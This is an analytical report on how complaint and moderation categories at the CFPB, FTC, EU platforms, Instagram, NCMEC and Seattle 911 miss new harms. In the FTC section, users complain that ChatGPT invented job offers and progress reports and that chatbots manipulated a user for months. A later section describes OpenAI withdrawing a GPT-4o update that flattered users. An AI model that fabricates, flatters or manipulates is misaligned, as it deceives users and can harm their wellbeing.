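Consumers, not AI, choose the category of a complaint to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and 98% of them complained online in 2024, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Intake Form*. The Bureau filed this statement to renew approval of its form. Since March 2015, consumers have also been able to let the Bureau publish their own description after it removes personal details, according to the CFPB's *Field reference*. Older complaints have labels in the database but no text.

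A classifier trained on this database therefore learns how consumers use the form, including their mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm. If one mortgage complaint in twenty ends up under a random heading, the classifier can still learn from the other nineteen where mortgage complaints belong. Mistakes that many people make in the same way do more harm, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from correct choices.

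The Bureau has revised its list several times. In December 2013 it replaced some of the issues for student loans, and in April 2017 and August 2023 it issued new lists for every product.

### How overdraft complaints scattered

An overdraft fee is what a bank charges when it pays for something that the customer's account cannot cover. In 2015 a research organisation argued that the form was hiding complaints about these fees. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Comment Letter to the CFPB Regarding the Consumer Complaint Database* (2015) points out that the form offered five broad issues for bank accounts and let people choose only one. The words "overdraft fees" appeared only in the small print under the last issue, "Problems caused by my funds being low". Pew found people describing overdraft fees under at least three of the five:

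| What the consumer described | Issue the consumer chose |
|---|---|
| Repeated overdraft and late fees, and a threat to write off the account | Account opening, closing, or management |
| $320 in overdraft fees, although the account had shown enough money | Problems caused by my funds being low |
| $140 in overdraft fees on the day of a deposit | Deposits and withdrawals |

Unlike rental debt before 2023, overdraft fees had a place on the form, but the same complaint also fitted other headings, so each choice is defensible. In the CFPB's figures for 2014, 47% of bank account complaints concerned opening, closing or managing an account and only 10% concerned low funds. If a tenth of the larger group had been about overdrafts, the share for low funds should have been about 15%. Pew had too few published descriptions to estimate the real number, and gave up counting overdraft complaints from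 the database.

It proposed putting "overdraft" in the title of the first option and letting people select every description that applied. The Bureau has adopted part of the first proposal.

| Form | Where a checking account holder found overdrafts |
|---|---|
| 2015 | In the small print under the fifth issue |
| April 2017 | As a sub-issue, "Overdrafts and overdraft fees", under the fourth issue, "Problem caused by your funds being low" |
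| August 2023 | In the same place, with "overdraft and other fees" now beside the issue's title |

In the 2017 form, the CFPB also listed fees in the description of "Managing an account", which came earlier in the form. In the 2023 form, it removed "fees" from that description but kept a sub-issue called "Fee problem" under the same issue. Consumers still choose a single issue. The CFPB was willing to name overdrafts in a title, since in 2017 it gave prepaid cards an issue called "Problem with overdraft".

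The wording also poorly suits the people most likely to complain. The CFPB's 2025 annual report describes consumers who had to pay overdraft fees despite having enough money in their accounts. Someone who believes she had enough money has little reason to click on "Problem caused by your funds being low".

The counts do not show whether the new wording helped. "Managing an account" was the most common issue among about 104,200 complaints about checking and savings accounts in 2025, and its monthly average was 52% higher than in the previous two years. The large 2014 category also included opening and closing an account, which are now separate issues, so the shares are not comparable. News also affects the totals, and the Bureau reports a spike in early 2025 after it announced several enforcement cases. A better test would be to read a random sample of complaints under each heading and count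 those about overdrafts.

### A new category and what people put in it

Belles reports in *Consumers misclassify issues in new CFPB complaint category* that a category created in August 2023 drew nearly 3,000 complaints in a year, 23% of all vehicle finance complaints. The trade publication Auto Finance News checked a random sample and judged that consumers had misclassified about a quarter of it.

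The figure of a quarter is rough. If the sample contained 40 complaints, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, and with 400 it would be between 21% and 29%. Misclassification is also partly a matter of judgement, and the publication is written for lenders, who are the subject of these complaints. A quarter is still plausible for a category that consumers had never seen before.

The category is probably "Repossession", the only new issue for vehicle loans in the 2023 form. Its sub-issues would confuse most people. Two of them, "Loan balance remaining after the vehicle is repossessed and sold" and "Deficiency balance after repossession", mean the same thing, but the second uses the lender's term. Borrowers who still have their cars could choose two others, about explaining the amount owed and offering payment assistance.

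If the sample was representative, about 750 of the 3,000 complaints belonged somewhere else. This does not give the true number of repossession complaints, because the sample did not include those that people filed under other headings. A classifier that sorted all 3,000 correctly would score only about 75% when tested against the consumers' labels.

### Old labels and false trends

The Bureau has a good reason to keep each complaint's original labels when the form changes, because they record what the consumer chose and a new label would be somebody else's judgement. But a chart that spans a revision can show a rise or fall caused only by the change in labels.

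Hudson Cook's *CFPB's Consumer Response Annual Report for 2024 Analyzes Increased Consumer Complaints*, a law firm's summary for the industry, says a "drastic increase" in repossession complaints may be a sign that people are struggling to keep their cars. That may be so, but "Repossession" had existed as an issue only since August 2023. The CFPB's report for 2025 compares the monthly average for the year with that of the previous two years. If people had filed a steady 250 repossession complaints a month throughout, the same method would give an average of only about 42 for 2022 and 2023, because the label existed for four of those 24 months. The complaints would then appear to have risen by about 500% in 2024.

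The effect depends on the kind of change, and an analyst can correct for some kinds more easily than others. All the examples come from the 2023 revision.

| Change | Example | What a chart shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | "Fraud or scam" became "Didn't provide services promised" for credit repair | Fraud complaints stop | Treat the two names as one |
| Move | Debt settlement left money transfers for a new product, "Debt or credit management" | Money transfer complaints fall | Count debt settlement in both places |
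| Split | "Credit card or prepaid card" became two products | Two new products start from zero | Divide the old records by type of card |
| Merger | "Money order" joined "Traveler's check or cashier's check" | Money order complaints vanish | Combine the two in the old records as well |
| New entry | "Rental debt" joined the list | Rental debt starts from zero | Read what people wrote |

An analyst can use the first two repairs to check whether repossessions really rose. The Bureau moved two of the sub-issues under "Repossession" from "Struggling to pay your loan" without renaming them, so their counts are continuous. For an entirely new entry, the analyst has only the text of the complaints. The Bureau holds all of that text, but outsiders can read it only where consumers agreed to publication.

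Residual categories can also grow for reasons unrelated to gaps in the list. "Other debt" included phone bills until 2023, when the CFPB gave rental and telecommunications debt their own categories. Yet "I do not know" and "Other debt" were the two most common types of debt in 2025, with monthly average complaints 240% and 111% higher, respectively, than in the previous two years. The CFPB attributes much of the rise in debt complaints to people who found debts they did not recognise on their credit reports. A new category would not help these people, because "I do not know" is an accurate answer for them.

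### Complaints about ChatGPT and other chatbots

Complaint tags are even less informative when the harm is new. FedScoop's *OpenAI Data Recovery Denial* is a file of complaints, mostly from 2025, that the FTC released. The complaints name OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI or Anthropic, and their claims are unverified.

Thirty-six complaints end with the full tag "Other-Other Update", and the edge of the page cuts it off on about 11 more. The true number may be higher, because the ends of other complaints are missing too. The file has no key to its tags. The most likely explanation is that a person or program changed the category to "Other" at two levels and noted the change in the comments. If so, a complaint without the tag may have a proper category in a part of the record that the FTC did not release.

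Software may have chosen some of the categories. One complaint ends with "#MLPredictedPSC" and another with "#BREPredictedPSC". "ML" usually stands for machine learning, and "PSC" probably stands for "product service code", a term for the FTC's categories. If so, a trained classifier sorted at least one of these complaints, but the file does not show how often this happened or whether a person checked the result.

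Whatever its exact meaning, the tag does not separate new harms from old ones:

| What the complainant described | Tag on the complaint |
|---|---|
| OpenAI refused to recover the data from a deleted account | "Other-Other Update" |
| ChatGPT's instructions wiped storage drives that held evidence for a lawsuit | None |
| Chatbots manipulated the user for four months and caused a breakdown | "Other-Other Update" |
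| OpenAI ran a secret psychological experiment on the user | None |
| Several chatbots had shown a new kind of consciousness | "Other-Other Update" |
| A website took money for a fake xAI cryptocurrency and sent nothing | "Other-Other Update" on one, none on most of the others |
| The government should ban Chinese AI | "Other-Other Update" |

The fake cryptocurrency is an old kind of fraud under a new name, and the request for a ban is an opinion about policy. Both complaints have the same tag as those from people who describe losing touch with reality or losing their peace of mind. Some of the most unusual complaints have no visible tag. One man reported that ChatGPT had told him for three months that he was a candidate for jobs at technology companies. He said it invented progress reports and two offer letters, and encouraged him to show the letters to his wife.

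The only other heading that recurs in the file is "Tech Platform Misconduct", which describes the kind of company but not the harm. An FTC analyst who wanted to know how many people had suffered delusions, distress or data loss would have to read the complaints.

Three complaints about charges for Anthropic's chatbot Claude show that a complaint's category can depend on where a person files it. Two have CFPB labels for ordinary payment problems, an overcharge on a card purchase and an unauthorised transaction. The third, about unauthorised monthly withdrawals from a checking account, has what looks like a damaged "Other-Other Update" tag, which apparently means the FTC classed it as miscellaneous.

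### Complaints written with AI

Some people in the FTC file evidently used a chatbot to write their complaints about chatbots. One complaint opens "Here's a version tailored for the FTC complaint", and another is headed "Short Version for FTC Web Form". Others contain unfilled blanks, such as "Your bank's case number if available". A complaint about OpenAI includes a link with a marker showing ChatGPT as the source, which ChatGPT adds to links in its answers.

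Four complaints share the title "Cross-Border Consumer Protection Demand" and most of their wording. The complainants objected when OpenAI withdrew an older model, and each added personal details, such as 24, 90 or 250 hours of work rewriting prompts. One left the placeholder "(Country)" where a country's name should have gone. The complainants may have used a shared template, and they may all be real people.

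Complaints written with chatbots are probably harder to sort. Software that groups complaints by similarity will easily find those that share a template, but a complaint that describes a rarer harm in the person's own words won't match any others. Chatbots also tend to put complaints in legal language. Many cite the same section of the FTC Act and ask for the same kind of investigation, so complaints about a billing dispute and a mental health crisis can use many of the same words.

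The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is concerned about the volume of complaints. In 2025 it received about 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting, an increase of 3,654% since 2019, and about 830,000 about everything else. It partly blames language models and software agents for the volume, but does not estimate how many complaints AI wrote. It also lists other causes, including credit repair firms, financial influencers, and consumers who complain again. One submission about credit reporting can go to as many as four companies, so the 5.8 million complaints could have come from as few as 1.45 million submissions.

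The large number of credit reporting complaints distorts the data for anyone who trains or tests a sorter. A program that labelled every complaint in 2025 "credit reporting" would have matched the consumer's choice 88% of the time. Only about 900 complaints, or one in every 7,400, were about deposit advances, so a sorter could misfile all of them with no visible effect on its accuracy.

The companies also decide which complaints remain visible. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints on suspicion of fraud and 63,200 as the work of unauthorised third parties. The Bureau does not publish complaints returned for these reasons, so any reports of new problems among them are missing from the public record. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the fraud returns. The three national credit bureaus receive similar complaints, often from the same submission, which suggests that this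 one applied a much looser test for fraud, although the other two may have been less vigilant.

### The dispute over the form

Credit bureaus and banks want the CFPB to screen complaints before they enter the system. In January 2026 the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus, asked the Bureau to tell consumers to contact a credit bureau first, to limit the number of complaints from one internet address or phone number, and to ask for more identification. It also wanted credit bureaus to be able to remove a complaint from the totals if the consumer had never contacted them. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges CFPB to improve complaint intake form, combat frivolous complaints* (2026) makes the banks' case that influencers and credit repair firms encourage people to challenge accurate information. The American Bankers Association wanted the notice about contacting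 a credit bureau first to cover disputes with banks as well.

The CFPB granted the first request by adding three pages of warnings to the form around 4 February 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2026). The pages tell consumers to dispute an error with the credit bureau and wait 45 days before complaining, and the last page asks them to confirm that they have done so. The CFPB argues that people were using its complaint system to get around the dispute process Congress created. It also plans new identity checks, but it kept the form's existing fields and options.

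The National Consumer Law Center, which acts for low-income consumers, opposes the changes and argues that real errors explain much of the complaint volume. In 2012 the FTC found verified errors in the credit reports of one consumer in five, or more than 40 million people. If an extra 1% of them complained about all three national bureaus, they would add 1.2 million complaints. The Center also notes that companies flagged only about 3% of credit-reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties.

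That argument is weaker for 2025, when companies gave administrative responses, which include suspected fraud, to 10% of these complaints, up from 2% in 2022 and 4% in 2023. But one company made most of the fraud returns, so the increase may reflect a change in its policy more than a change in the complaints. Neither side has direct evidence of how many complaints AI wrote.

The Center's other objection is that the warnings are written for disputes about accuracy, and many complaints about credit reporting do not fit that description. In 2024 about 691,100 complaints, or 30% of those about credit reporting, concerned improper use of a report, such as sharing it without consent. About 28,000 more concerned credit monitoring services, security freezes, or trouble getting a report at all. A consumer with one of these problems may have nothing to dispute with the credit bureau, and therefore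 be unable to confirm truthfully that she has filed a dispute.

The rule works especially badly for people who have difficulty submitting a dispute or getting information about one by phone. In 2025, 15,868 people complained of this. Some of them cannot complete the step that the form now requires, because they are complaining about that step. They can falsely confirm that they completed it, choose another category or give up, and giving up leaves no record.

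The credit bureaus' records would not settle which consumers had disputed an error before complaining to the CFPB. About 90% of consumers with accuracy problems told the CFPB they had done so, while in mid-2025 Equifax could find an earlier dispute for only 37% and TransUnion for about 30%. Some consumers may be wrong or untruthful, but the National Consumer Law Center blames the companies' poor record-keeping. The CFPB once required a dispute tracking number but dropped the requirement because it shut out people who had lost theirs or had trouble filing.

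Limits by address or phone number would have similar drawbacks. They would stop some automated filing, but they would also block complaints from people who are already hard to reach. People without home internet file from libraries and shelters, and some families share a phone.

### Testing a sorter on the database

Mukku and colleagues built their own list of topics from these complaints, but they did not test whether a language model given the official categories would detect a complaint that fit none of them. Past CFPB complaints used as examples in a prompt would include the labels that consumers chose, so if people routinely filed overdraft complaints under account management, the model would probably do the same.

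A researcher could use the 2023 revision to run the withheld-category test with a list that was actually in use. The model would use the 2017 list to sort complaints that people filed under "Rental debt" after August 2023. "Other debt" would be the best available answer, and the number of complaints the model put under credit card or mortgage debt would measure forced fits.

The researcher would have to read the complaints first, because some consumers will have chosen "Rental debt" by mistake. A recent model may also have seen the newer form in training, which lists rental debt as its own category. Older complaints would only partly avoid that problem, but they would be more useful. If a model sorted the descriptions published between 2017 and 2023 and filed under "Other debt" and "I do not know" into groups, the researcher could see in which month a group about rent first became large enough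 to notice, and how long the Bureau then took to add the category.

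## Records and cases from content moderation

A social media platform usually acts on a post only if the post breaks one of its rules or the law. If a user reports a harm that no rule covers, the platform can close the report, and outsiders will never see it. At the CFPB, a complaint filed under the wrong heading can still reach the company the consumer named.

### From a flag to an action

Suppose a user reports a comment under a teenager's photograph and picks a reason from the platform's menu. A harm classifier or a moderator then checks the comment against the written policies. If it breaks one, the platform can remove it, show it to fewer people or suspend the commenter's account. A comment that breaks no policy stays up, whatever reason the user chose.

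The EU has made part of this process public. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, platforms must explain each restriction to the user it affects and send a record of it to a public database, which opened in September 2023. The European Commission's *API and Schema* describes the main fields:

| Field | What the platform can enter |
|---|---|
| Source | Its own initiative, a notice of illegal content, a notice from a trusted flagger (an organisation with recognised expertise in illegal content), or another notification |
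| Automation | Whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated |
| Ground | Illegal, or against the platform's own terms |
| Category | One from a fixed list, with optional extra categories and keywords |
| Action | For example removal, reduced visibility, an age limit or account suspension |

The platform chooses the category, and no field shows whether a person or a program made that choice. According to the European Commission, platforms marked 43% of decisions as fully automated in the six months to early September 2026, but that figure covers the decision, not the choice of category.

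The database covers only restrictions, so a platform submits no record when it receives a report, finds no matching rule and leaves the post up. The records can show how often platforms use a residual category when they act, but not how many harms their rules leave out.

They also cannot reliably show how many actions began with a report. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports for the second half of 2025. The two counts of actions that followed ordinary notices of illegal content should match.

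| Platform | Actions after notices, in the database | Actions after notices, in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | None | 388,095 |

Snapchat's two figures for moderation actions differ by a factor of almost 600. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced in March 2026 that people could now easily compare moderation volumes across platforms, because both sources use the same categories. Shared categories are of limited use while the sources' counts differ this much.

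### How often platforms use the catch-all

Researchers sometimes overstate how much of the database is in a residual category. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) puts the share at more than 99.8%. That figure comes from *Automated Transparency* (2024), where it is the share of records whose ground is a breach of the platform's terms rather than the law. A record with that ground can still have "Violence" as its category.

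Audits of the category field found much lower shares on the eight largest social media platforms. Until July 2025, the main catch-all category was "Scope of platform service".

| Source | Period | Records | Share in the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* | First two months, 2023 | 156 million | 49.06% of all records |
| *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) | First 100 days, 2023–24 | 353 million | 42.68% on average |
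| *When Transparency Falls Short* | July to October 2024 | 573 million | 41.04% on average |

TikTok supplied 64% of the records in the first row, so that figure mostly describes TikTok. The fall between the other two rows is small, but individual platforms changed more. YouTube and Snapchat used the catch-all much less in 2024, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more.

The old catch-all category was defined to include nudity, goods a platform prohibits, and restrictions by age, country or language. Some of these records belonged there, as the Commission intended, so even the 41% figure does not mean that two-fifths of the content was hard to classify.

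Some records were labelled "other" because platforms had not finished matching their own policies to the Commission's list, which is less detailed. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found that about 83% of YouTube's records in the first 100 days had a keyword, and that it was always "other". YouTube explained that its mapping was not yet complete. Most of these records involved known harms rather than new ones, and many of those were advertisements.

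The list also makes the catch-all easy to overuse. Ranucci and colleagues point out that any post that breaks a rule also breaks the platform's terms, so a category for other violations of the terms is never strictly wrong. Most of the official categories describe harms, so some commercial and administrative rules, such as a requirement that sellers verify their identity, have no category of their own.

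Researchers tried to measure the problem by having GPT-4.1 sort passages from the terms of 31 services into the official categories. The model chose the catch-all for 21.4% of its labels, more than any other category. This is weak evidence, because when one of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, only 12% of the model's catch-all labels matched. The visible overlap in the official definitions is better evidence of the problem.

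*When Transparency Falls Short* uses the 2024 European elections to show how vague categories make increases in moderation hard to explain. LinkedIn's actions rose sharply on 11 September 2024. The researchers could link the rise to the elections because LinkedIn had used the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections, and the comments involved dated from mid-July. When TikTok suspended accounts in bulk on 10 May, its records gave only general reasons, so the researchers could not tell whether the suspensions were related to the elections. Facebook's peak on 29 September was equally unclear because every record cited the same section of Meta's terms.

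### A new list in July 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Commission changed the categories to match new rules for the platforms' transparency reports. These were the main changes:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Scope of platform service" | "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" |
| "Pornography or sexualized content" | No category, but "Adult sexual material" is a keyword |
| "Non-consensual behaviour" | No category, but sharing intimate material without consent is a keyword |
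| None | "Cyber violence" and "Cyber violence against women" |
| None | "Consumer information infringements" |
| None | "Type of alleged illegal content not specified by the notifier" |

The last addition separates reports with too little information from reports that lack a category, much as medical coders separate "unspecified" from "other". The main catch-all's new name also describes it more accurately than the old one did.

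Losing the category for pornography may make the statistics worse. According to Ranucci and colleagues, the keyword for adult sexual material now belongs to the catch-all category. Pinterest filed 81% of its records under pornography in the first two months of the database. If it follows the new list and still removes the same things, most of its records will move to the catch-all, and catch-all use will surge even though Pinterest's moderation hasn't changed. As with the CFPB's 2023 revision, the old records keep their old labels.

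The new catch-all was the most common category in the 3.8 billion records that 367 platforms submitted in the six months to early September 2026. That ranking is probably weak evidence about social media. Google Shopping supplied 68% of all records in the database's first 100 days, and *Automated Transparency* found that its most common reason was promotional text on a product picture. Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, describes the database as very different from the platforms' periodic totals. One difference is that anyone can filter it by platform, which an analyst should do before drawing conclusions from its totals.

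### What Instagram's users reported when asked

Finding harms that the rules leave out requires asking people about their experiences without first asking which rule was broken. Instagram did this in the summer of 2021. The results became public through Arturo Béjar, a former engineering leader at its parent company, Meta, who testified to the US Senate in November 2023. An internal presentation, Instagram (2024), became a court exhibit two months later.

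Meta already ran a survey focused on experiences that violated its policies. According to the presentation, other things also cause bad experiences, so the new survey took its 22 topics from everything users had told the company, including reports, interviews and app store reviews. People, not AI, chose the topics and answered the questions.

Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, a random sample of users each answered five randomly chosen questions from the 22. They could answer yes in the last seven days, yes but longer ago, or no. Users who reported recent bad experiences then answered further questions about one of them, such as where it happened and who was responsible.

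In the past week, 51.6% of all respondents had had at least one of the five experiences they were asked about. The share was 57.3% among those aged 16 and 17 and 31.2% among those over 44. At least nine of the 22 questions concern matters such as too many advertisements, the app crashing, difficulty posting a picture or too few people seeing one's posts, so the figures do not show that half of Instagram's users suffered abuse in a week. The share who had any of the 22 experiences must have been higher than 51.6%, because each person was asked about only five.

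The results for single topics are more useful:

| Experience in the past week | Finding |
|---|---|
| Feeling worse about oneself because of others' posts, ages 13–15 | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys |
| Being bullied, ages 13–15 | 8.6% of girls, 14.4% of boys |
| Seeing someone else bullied | 31.1% at ages 22–26, 10.6% at 45 and over |
| Unwanted sexual advances | 68.6% of those affected received one in a direct message, and 93.8% did not know the sender |

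The first row is the clearest example of a harm that matches no rule. A girl who feels worse after seeing a friend's holiday pictures has nothing to report, because the friend did nothing wrong. Removing the pictures would be absurd, but Instagram could change how many such pictures it shows her. The people who design the feed would have to make that change, and a system that turns every report into a decision about one post can't send such a report to them.

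Other cases are closer to what the rules cover. According to Media Matters, a group that monitors the US media, Meta's rules did not clearly prohibit adults from flooding the comments on a teenager's posts with kiss emojis. Each emoji is harmless out of context, so a moderator who looks at one comment at a time will find no violation, even though the teenager sees all of them.

Many people who had a bad experience on Instagram never reported it in any form that the company could sort. They most often blocked or muted the account, and the next most common response was closing the app. These responses may help the user, but the company doesn't learn what happened from them.

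### Why the company's own figures looked better

Meta publishes the prevalence of violating content, which is the estimated share of views that go to posts that break its rules. These shares are usually small fractions of one percent. Béjar argued that the gap between them and the survey results showed that Meta's definitions were wrong.

The gap alone does not prove this, because one measure counts views and the other counts users. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 views are of bullying and a user sees 1,000 posts a week. If the bullying is spread evenly, her chance of seeing at least one example is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. A prevalence of 0.05% is then compatible with about two in five users seeing bullying in a given week, even if the rules cover every case. In practice the share would be lower, because some users see far more bullying than others.

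Prevalence counts only content that breaks a rule, so it cannot reveal harms that the rules miss. Narrowing the rules can make it fall. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. It later reported that violating content had stayed largely unchanged in most areas from January to April. GLAAD, which campaigns for LGBTQ people, objected that these figures come only from internal data. Posts that the old rules banned and the new ones allow no longer count, so the figure could stay stable while the posts that people had complained about increased.

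GLAAD and two other campaign groups surveyed about 7,000 users from groups that Meta's hateful conduct policy is meant to protect, and most felt less safe after Meta weakened it, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*. The organisers opposed the change and did not survey a random sample of all users, so the results are evidence that some people had worse experiences but not of how many did.

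Meta's spokesman responded to the Instagram figures by saying that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. The second point is fair, because two people may describe the same message differently and Meta could not remove posts based on such answers. But a precise definition would have excluded the experiences that the survey was meant to find.

Béjar wanted Instagram to let people describe these experiences in the app. More than two years after the survey, he told the Senate that a teenager still had no way to tell Instagram that she had received an unwanted sexual advance.

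### Generative AI in reports of child abuse material

US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes the reports to police. Companies submit most reports through software, and NCMEC's reporting format lets them mark a file as made by generative AI. Staff or software at the company decide whether to do so.

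NCMEC's counts of reports connected with generative AI have risen quickly:

| Period | Reports connected with generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About 4,700 |
| 2024 | About 67,000 |
| First half of 2025 | About 485,000 |
| All of 2025 | More than 1 million |

NCMEC attributed most of the 2025 reports to Amazon, which had found the material while checking data for training its AI models. Much of it may have been older material not made by AI, so the increase does not measure how much more AI-generated material people made. The same label covered both AI-generated images and images found in training data, although police would have to handle them quite differently. NCMEC said that Amazon's reports did not show where the material came from, which left investigators with little to act on.

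The count of AI-generated material can also be too low. Stanford researchers who interviewed platform staff and police found in 2025 that platforms generally reported child sexual abuse material without trying to work out whether AI had made it. The platforms left that to NCMEC and the police, who need to know whether a picture shows a real child in danger. An optional field helps only if the sender fills it in, and TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left every optional field empty in the European database's 2024 data.

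The EU added a separate keyword for abuse material that contains deepfakes, or AI-altered likenesses, in the July 2025 revision. It already had one for intimate deepfakes of adults.

### OpenAI adds two kinds of harm to its tests

AI companies keep lists of harms too, and test each new model against them before release. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis or mania, to the standard tests for its future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm, but a model could pass all of those and still encourage a delusion.

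OpenAI had known about the first of these harms, emotional reliance, for some time. A section of its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, described early testers who spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and proposed further study. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional use of ChatGPT.

In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some expert testers had noticed before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company had no release test for this fault and trusted the tests it did have. In August it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Meanwhile, people were complaining to the FTC about the same kinds of harm, and some of their complaints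 carry what appears to be a double "Other" label.

When OpenAI announced the new tests, it estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method could change the estimates a great deal. Still, a problem that affects one user in 1,400 would hardly show up in a general measure of quality, so it needed its own test.

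The addition concerns how OpenAI tests models, not how it sorts user reports. It makes a new model less likely to cause a known kind of harm but does not help identify new kinds.

### How long a new category takes

The dates in these cases allow only rough estimates of the delay:

| Harm | Earliest dated sign | New category | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual advances on Instagram | Survey, July 2021 | None by November 2023, according to Béjar | At least 28 months |
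| Abuse material made with AI, at NCMEC | Powerful image generators become freely available, August 2022 | Separate count for 2023 | At most about 16 months |
| Abuse material with deepfakes, in the EU database | NCMEC's count for 2023 | Keyword, July 2025 | 18 to 30 months |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | OpenAI's safety report, August 2024 | Standard test, October 2025 | At least 14 months |

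The starting dates are the weakest part of the table. The first row starts in July 2021, when Instagram asked about unwanted advances, but people had surely received them for years. The second row uses the release date of a technology in place of the date its misuse was first reported, which nobody outside the companies and NCMEC can determine. The first reports of a new harm are in a company's files under some older label. An outsider looking for them has the same problem as a researcher looking for rent disputes under "Other debt", but has no public database to search.

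It can also be unclear when a delay ends. YouTube could have used the EU's specific keywords from the first day, but it marked everything "other" until it had matched its own policies to the list. A category may therefore exist for months before reports can be assigned to it. NCMEC's count does not show when its field for generative AI became available or how many companies used it.

Any average of such delays would also be too short, because it could include only harms that eventually received a category. The Instagram case, for example, has no end date in the table, so the average would omit one of the longest delays. The table cannot include harms that nobody has yet described, which may have waited longest.

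## Cases from public services

When a public service sends a request to the wrong place, the person who made it can lose time in an emergency or money they are entitled to. AI made few of the sorting decisions in the cases below. Dispatchers, police officers and the requesters themselves made most of them, often under fixed rules.

### Seattle's 911 medical calls

Seattle Fire Department dispatchers decide how to handle each 911 medical call. Since February 2022, they have transferred some callers with minor problems to nurses at a call centre in Texas, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance*. The nurses may suggest a clinic or self-care, or order an ambulance or a ride-share car. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the city's usual standards for ambulance arrival do not cover these callers. Some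 may wait hours, and the city does not track how long.

Since December 2023, AI has influenced which callers dispatchers send to the nurse line. Software from the Danish company Corti listens to every 911 medical call and messages the dispatcher when a call seems suitable for the line. Dispatchers can ignore the message without penalty. The department had signed an agreement with Corti in 2019, but at first it used the AI only to check completed calls.

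The department's medical director credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, which a spokesperson later corrected to 32%. Neither figure shows whether the transfers were right. The additional callers may all have had minor problems that dispatchers used to send ambulances for, or some may have needed an ambulance. The department has no figures on whether the AI improves outcomes for callers. The medical director had also hoped that dispatchers would start using the nurse line at similar rates, but they did not. He still wants to extend the prompts to more serious calls.

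None of these figures separates unusual calls from ordinary ones, so the risk to unusual callers has to be inferred from the system's design. The live prompts only suggest the nurse line. If the software does not recognise a problem and shows no prompt, the caller gets the ordinary procedure, which is a safe default. The danger is a prompt on a call that sounds minor but is not, such as a heart attack that the caller describes as indigestion. The dispatcher can overrule the prompt, but the volunteers who looked for animals in photographs followed the AI's label more often when they were unsure, and dispatchers are probably least sure about unusual calls.

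In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the department that the AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended safeguards, including telling the public, but these apparently led to almost no action. EMS1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) lists accents, disabilities and race among the possible sources of bias. Accents and speech impairments can make a common medical problem sound unfamiliar to software. Without outcome figures, nobody can tell whether her prediction came true. Experts have called on the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

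OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, links the system to delayed responses and a wrongful-death lawsuit, but the AI probably had no part in the decision behind that lawsuit. The lawsuit that Beekman describes concerns Pamela Hogan, who called 911 in 2022 and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance ordered through the nurse line. She never got care and later died in her apartment. The live prompts began the following year, so they cannot have influenced her transfer.

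The 911 agencies in nearby Snohomish and Kitsap counties have given AI a larger role. They recently began using AI agents to answer nonemergency lines, so a caller who reports an emergency there depends on the software to detect it.

### What a dispatcher does with an unknown problem

Emergency services have long had a procedure for calls that fit no description. The Medical Priority Dispatch System, a script that many dispatch centres use, has a protocol called "Unknown Problem". A dispatcher chooses it, and fixed rules then set the priority. For example, when a driver who did not stop reports a man lying beside a road, the call gets a medium priority if the driver saw him move or talk, and one of the highest if the driver cannot tell whether he is alive. The protocol has separate codes for a medical alarm that gives no information about the patient, and for a caller whose language nobody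 at the centre understands.

Each local service decides which vehicles to send for each code, but no code for an unknown problem has the lowest urgency. Doubt about whether the patient is alive raises the priority. In most complaint systems, by contrast, an unclear report waits in a miscellaneous queue.

The protocol sends some ambulances to people who are asleep, but a wasted trip does far less harm than ignoring a cardiac arrest. Mistakes by a city's pothole department do less harm, so it can let unclear reports wait.

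### India's grievance portal

India's Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS) takes complaints about problems with government services, such as unsafe roads or unpaid benefits. The portal received 196,133 grievances in June 2026, according to the monthly report of the department that runs it (DARPG, 2026).

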